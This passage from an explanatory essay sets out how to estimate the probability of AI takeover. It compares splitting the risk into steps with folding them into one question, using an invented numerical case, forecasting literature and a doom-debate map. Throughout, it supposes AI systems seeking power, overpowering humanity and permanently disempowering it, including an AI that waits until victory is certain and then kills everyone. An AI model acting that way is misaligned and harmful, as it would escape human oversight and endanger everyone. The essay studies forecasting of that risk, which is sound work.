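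Someone who folds the three events into one question may picture only a strong AI, perhaps because most stories are about that kind, and answer 77%. This is correct for a world with strong AI, but they forgot to multiply it by the 30% chance of being in that world. Multiplying gives 23.1%, which leaves out only the 0.7 percentage points that come from weaker systems. Someone could also make the opposite mistake, picturing only a weaker AI and answering 1%.

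The people who answer 10.7% and 77% may agree about everything in the first table. The first left the chance of strong AI at 30% when it should have risen to 93%, and the second put it at 100% from the start. More evidence about hacking or robot factories wouldn't settle their disagreement. Averaging their answers gives 44%, almost twice the correct figure.

### Changing the chance of strong AI

The next table changes only the 30%.

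| Chance of strong AI | Correct split | Correct total | Total without updating | Total picturing only strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52%, 12%, 75% | 4.8% | 2.1% | 77% |
| 10% | 54%, 19%, 83% | 8.6% | 3.3% | 77% |
| 30% | 62%, 42%, 91% | 23.8% | 10.7% | 77% |
| 50% | 70%, 60%, 93% | 39.0% | 22.4% | 77% |
| 90% | 86%, 85%, 95% | 69.4% | 62.7% | 77% |

Each extra percentage point on the chance of strong AI adds about 0.76 points to the total, while an extra point on the chance that a strong system seeks power adds about 0.26. Two people who agree about how each kind of AI would behave could therefore still give totals of 8.6% and 69.4% if they disagree about how likely strong AI is.

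Both mistakes shrink as strong AI becomes more certain, because there is less uncertainty about the AI's strength left to resolve. At a 10% chance of strong AI, failing to update makes the total 2.6 times too low, and picturing only strong AI makes it nine times too high. At 90%, both totals are within about 11% of the correct one.

### A procedure

1. Fix the events. Write down what would count as power-seeking, overpowering and permanent disempowerment, and by what date, then use the same wording for the split and folded versions. Carlsmith warns that people who disagree about one of his premises may not have the same thing in mind, though someone working alone can at least stick to one interpretation.

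2. State the capability assumed. Describe how strong the AI is compared with the world's defences, and give a probability to at least two levels. Svarc's point that nation-states often have conflicting goals but don't inevitably destroy one another shows why this matters. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sympathise with the point, but answer that states deter each other because their powers are comparable, and that humans may have no way to deter a vastly more powerful AI. The comparison with states is much more reassuring about weaker AI than about strong AI.

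3. Estimate the folded step first, before you have calculated a product that might influence you. Do this separately for each level of capability, then take the weighted average. In the invented case, the two estimates are 77% and 1%.

4. Estimate the split steps conditionally. Before each one, ask how likely strong AI is now that the earlier events have happened. If a successful takeover would surprise you, work out what would best explain it before you estimate whether it would last.

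5. Reconcile the two totals by finding the figure that is wrong. Don't just average them.

6. List the omitted routes, such as people misusing AI or gradually handing over control to it. Give each one a rough probability, even if it is zero, and count only the futures that the chain doesn't already cover.

The fifth step can reveal some errors. A folded estimate can't be higher than any of the split steps, so someone who gives a 62% chance that the systems seek power can't consistently give a folded estimate of 77%. If your probability of success is the same before and after you assume an attempt, you have probably failed to update, unless you think attempts reveal nothing about the AI. If the split and folded estimates match for strong AI and for weaker AI but the totals differ, you have weighted the two kinds of AI differently. If a gap remains after these checks, the folded question may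 cover routes that the split steps leave out.

### Estimating from both ends

A list of omitted routes can't include the ones nobody has thought of. To limit the resulting error, Dung proposes estimating both a lower and an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, a reply to *AI Survival Stories*. An argument for catastrophe covers only some of the ways it could happen, so it gives a lower bound. A list of survival stories covers only some of the ways humanity could survive, so the chance that they all fail is an upper bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate is wrong.

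In the invented case, someone who considers only takeovers by strong AI gets a lower bound of 23.1%. Suppose they then list two ways humans could keep power: the systems never seek it, or an attempt fails. They forget that humans might recover from a takeover, so their upper bound is 62% × 42%, or about 26%. The correct 23.8% lies between the two bounds. If they had failed to update on the attempt, their upper bound would have been 62% × 30.5%, or 18.9%, and they could have spotted the mistake because that is below the lower bound.

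The test can't catch a mistake that affects both bounds. Someone who wrongly puts the chance of strong AI at 60% gets bounds of about 46% and 50%, which look consistent. The lower bound also depends on the accuracy of its inputs. A person who pictures only strong AI would give a lower bound of 77%, which is three times the correct total.

Dung's main example of a missing survival story is a world with many superhuman AI systems that keep getting stronger. Many of them are misaligned, and humans may have no control over some of them. Humanity survives because any system that tried to take over might have to beat the others. Similarly, no single person can cause an existential catastrophe, and a large group that wanted to kill or permanently suppress everybody else would struggle to coordinate. Cappelen and colleagues had counted such worlds under oversight.

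Dung cares less about the classification than about whether people considered these worlds when they chose a number for oversight. Instead of making the premises of a catastrophe argument general enough to cover everything, people can describe several specific "destruction stories" and add up their probabilities, without counting any future twice. Adding a fifth story called "anything else" wouldn't help, because it is hard to estimate the chance of something when you don't know what it contains. Dung sees a similar problem with the all-covering premises.

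Cappelen and colleagues agree that their method gives an upper bound in principle, but doubt that the bound is much too high. They compare the method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to your party. You list the obvious reasons for not coming, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The friend might stay away for some other reason, but that would be fairly bizarre.

How much a missing story matters depends on its chance of saving humanity after all the listed ones have failed. For the moderate optimist in *AI Survival Stories*, a fifth story with a 10% chance would lower the risk of destruction from 6.25% to 5.6%, while one with a 50% chance would halve it to 3.1%. People have skipped so many parties that we know why they do it, which is why the party comparison makes the smaller correction seem natural. Nobody has watched a civilisation live through the arrival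 of superhuman AI, so it would be less surprising if the list of survival stories left out something important.

The three philosophers are willing to add worlds with many superhuman systems as a fifth story, and they offer a simple model of why these worlds might be safer. Suppose, for example, that each system has a 50% chance of being aligned. If one system dominates, humanity has a 50% chance of survival. If there are many systems, about half will be aligned, and if they all bargain peacefully, the aligned half should get about half of the world's resources, so humanity survives with a smaller share. The philosophers admit that the systems might fight instead, that the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity anyway, or that the aligned ones might be less capable and so bargain badly.

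This answers only part of Dung's point. The model relies on aligned systems bargaining on humanity's behalf, but in Dung's example all the systems could be misaligned. Humans would then depend on the systems obstructing each other, and the model gives no reason to expect humans to receive anything.

### The doom-debate map

A tree can include several routes at once. In *We made a map of the doom debate* (2026), Sean Herrington and eight other participants in AI Safety Camp, a research programme, present an online tree for estimating AI risk. Users choose a danger, such as human extinction, and a period, such as 30 years. At each branching point they divide the possible worlds into two groups, A and not A, and the website calculates

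P(danger) = P(A) × P(danger given A) + P(not A) × P(danger given not A)

This is the same weighted average as in the invented case, where A was strong AI. The map has four branching points:

- whether AI makes the danger more likely;
- if it does, whether most of the danger comes from one AI or several;
- if it comes from one, whether that AI has an internal model of the danger it is causing;
- if it has such a model, whether it expects the danger to happen.

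A simple missile-detection system could be dangerous without any internal model of the danger if a nuclear power trusted it to retaliate. Building the tree made the group realise they had been assuming that a dangerous AI would want the catastrophe. They came to think it significantly more likely that a powerful and otherwise aligned AI would cause one by mistake.

The map splits the future into kinds of world rather than splitting the takeover into successive events. At the end of each branch, the user gives a single probability of catastrophe that must cover the attempt, its success and whether the loss is permanent. None of the four branching points concerns how strong the AI is compared with human defences. One commenter thought the map lacked questions about how fast AI will improve, whether current alignment techniques will keep working and whether governments will take extinction risk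 seriously. Another thought the last two branching points had nothing to do with forecasting the risk. Someone conceded in reply that any structure meant for everyone will have parts that are meaningless to some people and essential to others.

Another member of the project describes a different version in the forum post *are we locked into p doom*. That version made capability explicit, with a "model capacity" branch that had about a dozen subdivisions. The external environment branch had only two nodes, human policy and the continued ability to develop AI. According to the post, both could reasonably be considered certain already, so giving them probabilities is almost pointless.

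Adding branches to a tree doesn't lower its total the way adding premises to a chain can. Each branching point takes an average, so when the map's reset button sets every value to 50%, the total is 50% however many branches the tree has. But 50% isn't a neutral answer, and people who don't know what to enter may stay too close to it.

Users can also fold part of the tree by entering a probability higher up. The figures below it remain but no longer affect the total. A button switches between the entered figure and the one calculated from the branches, so users can easily compare the folded and split estimates.

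The website can also compare two people's trees by swapping one figure between them. In one example, A and B put the risk in worlds with multiple AIs at 10% and 15%. Adopting B's figure would raise A's total by 2.2 percentage points, while adopting A's would lower B's by 2.4. The effects differ because, as these numbers imply, A gives such worlds a 44% chance and B gives them 48%. Agreeing on one branch can also widen the gap between the totals. If A is more optimistic than B about that branch but more pessimistic about everything else, adopting B's figure raises a total that was already higher than B's.

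Users who are unsure of a figure can enter a range, and the website draws values at random to find a range for the total. The recommended setting treats the uncertainties as independent, which can bring back the hidden-variable problem. If AI turns out stronger than expected, several figures may be too low at once. Carlsmith tried random sampling on his own premises and found that it narrowed the range of totals slightly but missed some correlations.

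### When to split and when to fold

Splitting is most useful when people want to find out why they disagree, choose what to do or learn from events. Carlsmith says he would be much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one of his premises was false. A good test for keeping a premise separate is whether learning the answer would change anybody's estimate or plans. If it wouldn't, the premise can probably be folded into another step.

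Choosing an intervention from a split chain still requires care, because changing one step can change the others. Suppose a new training method stops all the weaker systems in the invented case from seeking power but has no effect on strong ones. The chance of an attempt falls from 62% to 27%, but the total falls only from 23.8% to 23.1%, because all the remaining attempts are by strong systems, which succeed 90% of the time and then keep power 95% of the time. If you left the other two figures at 42% and 91%, you would wrongly get a total of about 10%. A method that worked only on strong systems would cut the chance of an attempt by less, to 35%, but reduce the total to 0.7%.

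Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same effect for recovery. A measure that mostly prevents recoverable catastrophes lowers the chance of recovering from those that remain, even though it makes humanity safer overall. They recommend judging interventions by their effect on total risk.

A split estimate is also easier to update after an incident. Suppose the systems in the invented case try to take over and humans stop them. This happens in 2,700 of the futures with strong AI and 33,250 of those with weaker AI, so the chance that the AI is strong falls from 30% to 7.5%. If the same systems tried again under the same conditions, their chance of success would be about 11% instead of 42%. Someone with only a folded estimate of 23.8% couldn't tell from that number how far to lower it. The 11% figure would no longer apply once a company deployed a much stronger system.

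This kind of updating is one reason researchers use *Bayesian networks*, diagrams that show how events affect one another, with probabilities attached. The invented case is a very small network in which capability affects all three events. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain that these networks can represent an attack whose later stages depend on earlier ones, and can take in new evidence from capability tests, deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, and real incidents. But large networks are hard to compute, and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities for them. The paper also warns that traditional methods from nuclear and aerospace engineering assume people can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for general-purpose AI.

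Folding works better when the events are nearly inseparable. If an AI waits until it is almost sure to win and then kills everyone within a few hours, the attempt, the victory and the permanent loss are practically one event. Asking about them separately mostly gives people more chances to be too cautious. Someone who is 98% sure of the whole sequence, but never gives any of the three steps more than 95%, will get at most about 86% when the steps are multiplied. Folding can also make different people's answers easier to compare because, as Carlsmith notes, the overall probability of permanent disempowerment by 2070 is less ambiguous than some of the steps towards it.

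An estimator can also do both, by grouping possible worlds by how strong the AI is and choosing separately for each group. In the invented example, a single figure of 77% is enough for strong AI because each event is likely to follow the one before. Weaker systems often try to take over but rarely succeed, and those that do usually lose power again, so it makes sense to estimate each step separately. In the example, weaker systems account for only 3% of permanent takeovers but 92% of failed attempts, which people would have a chance to learn from.
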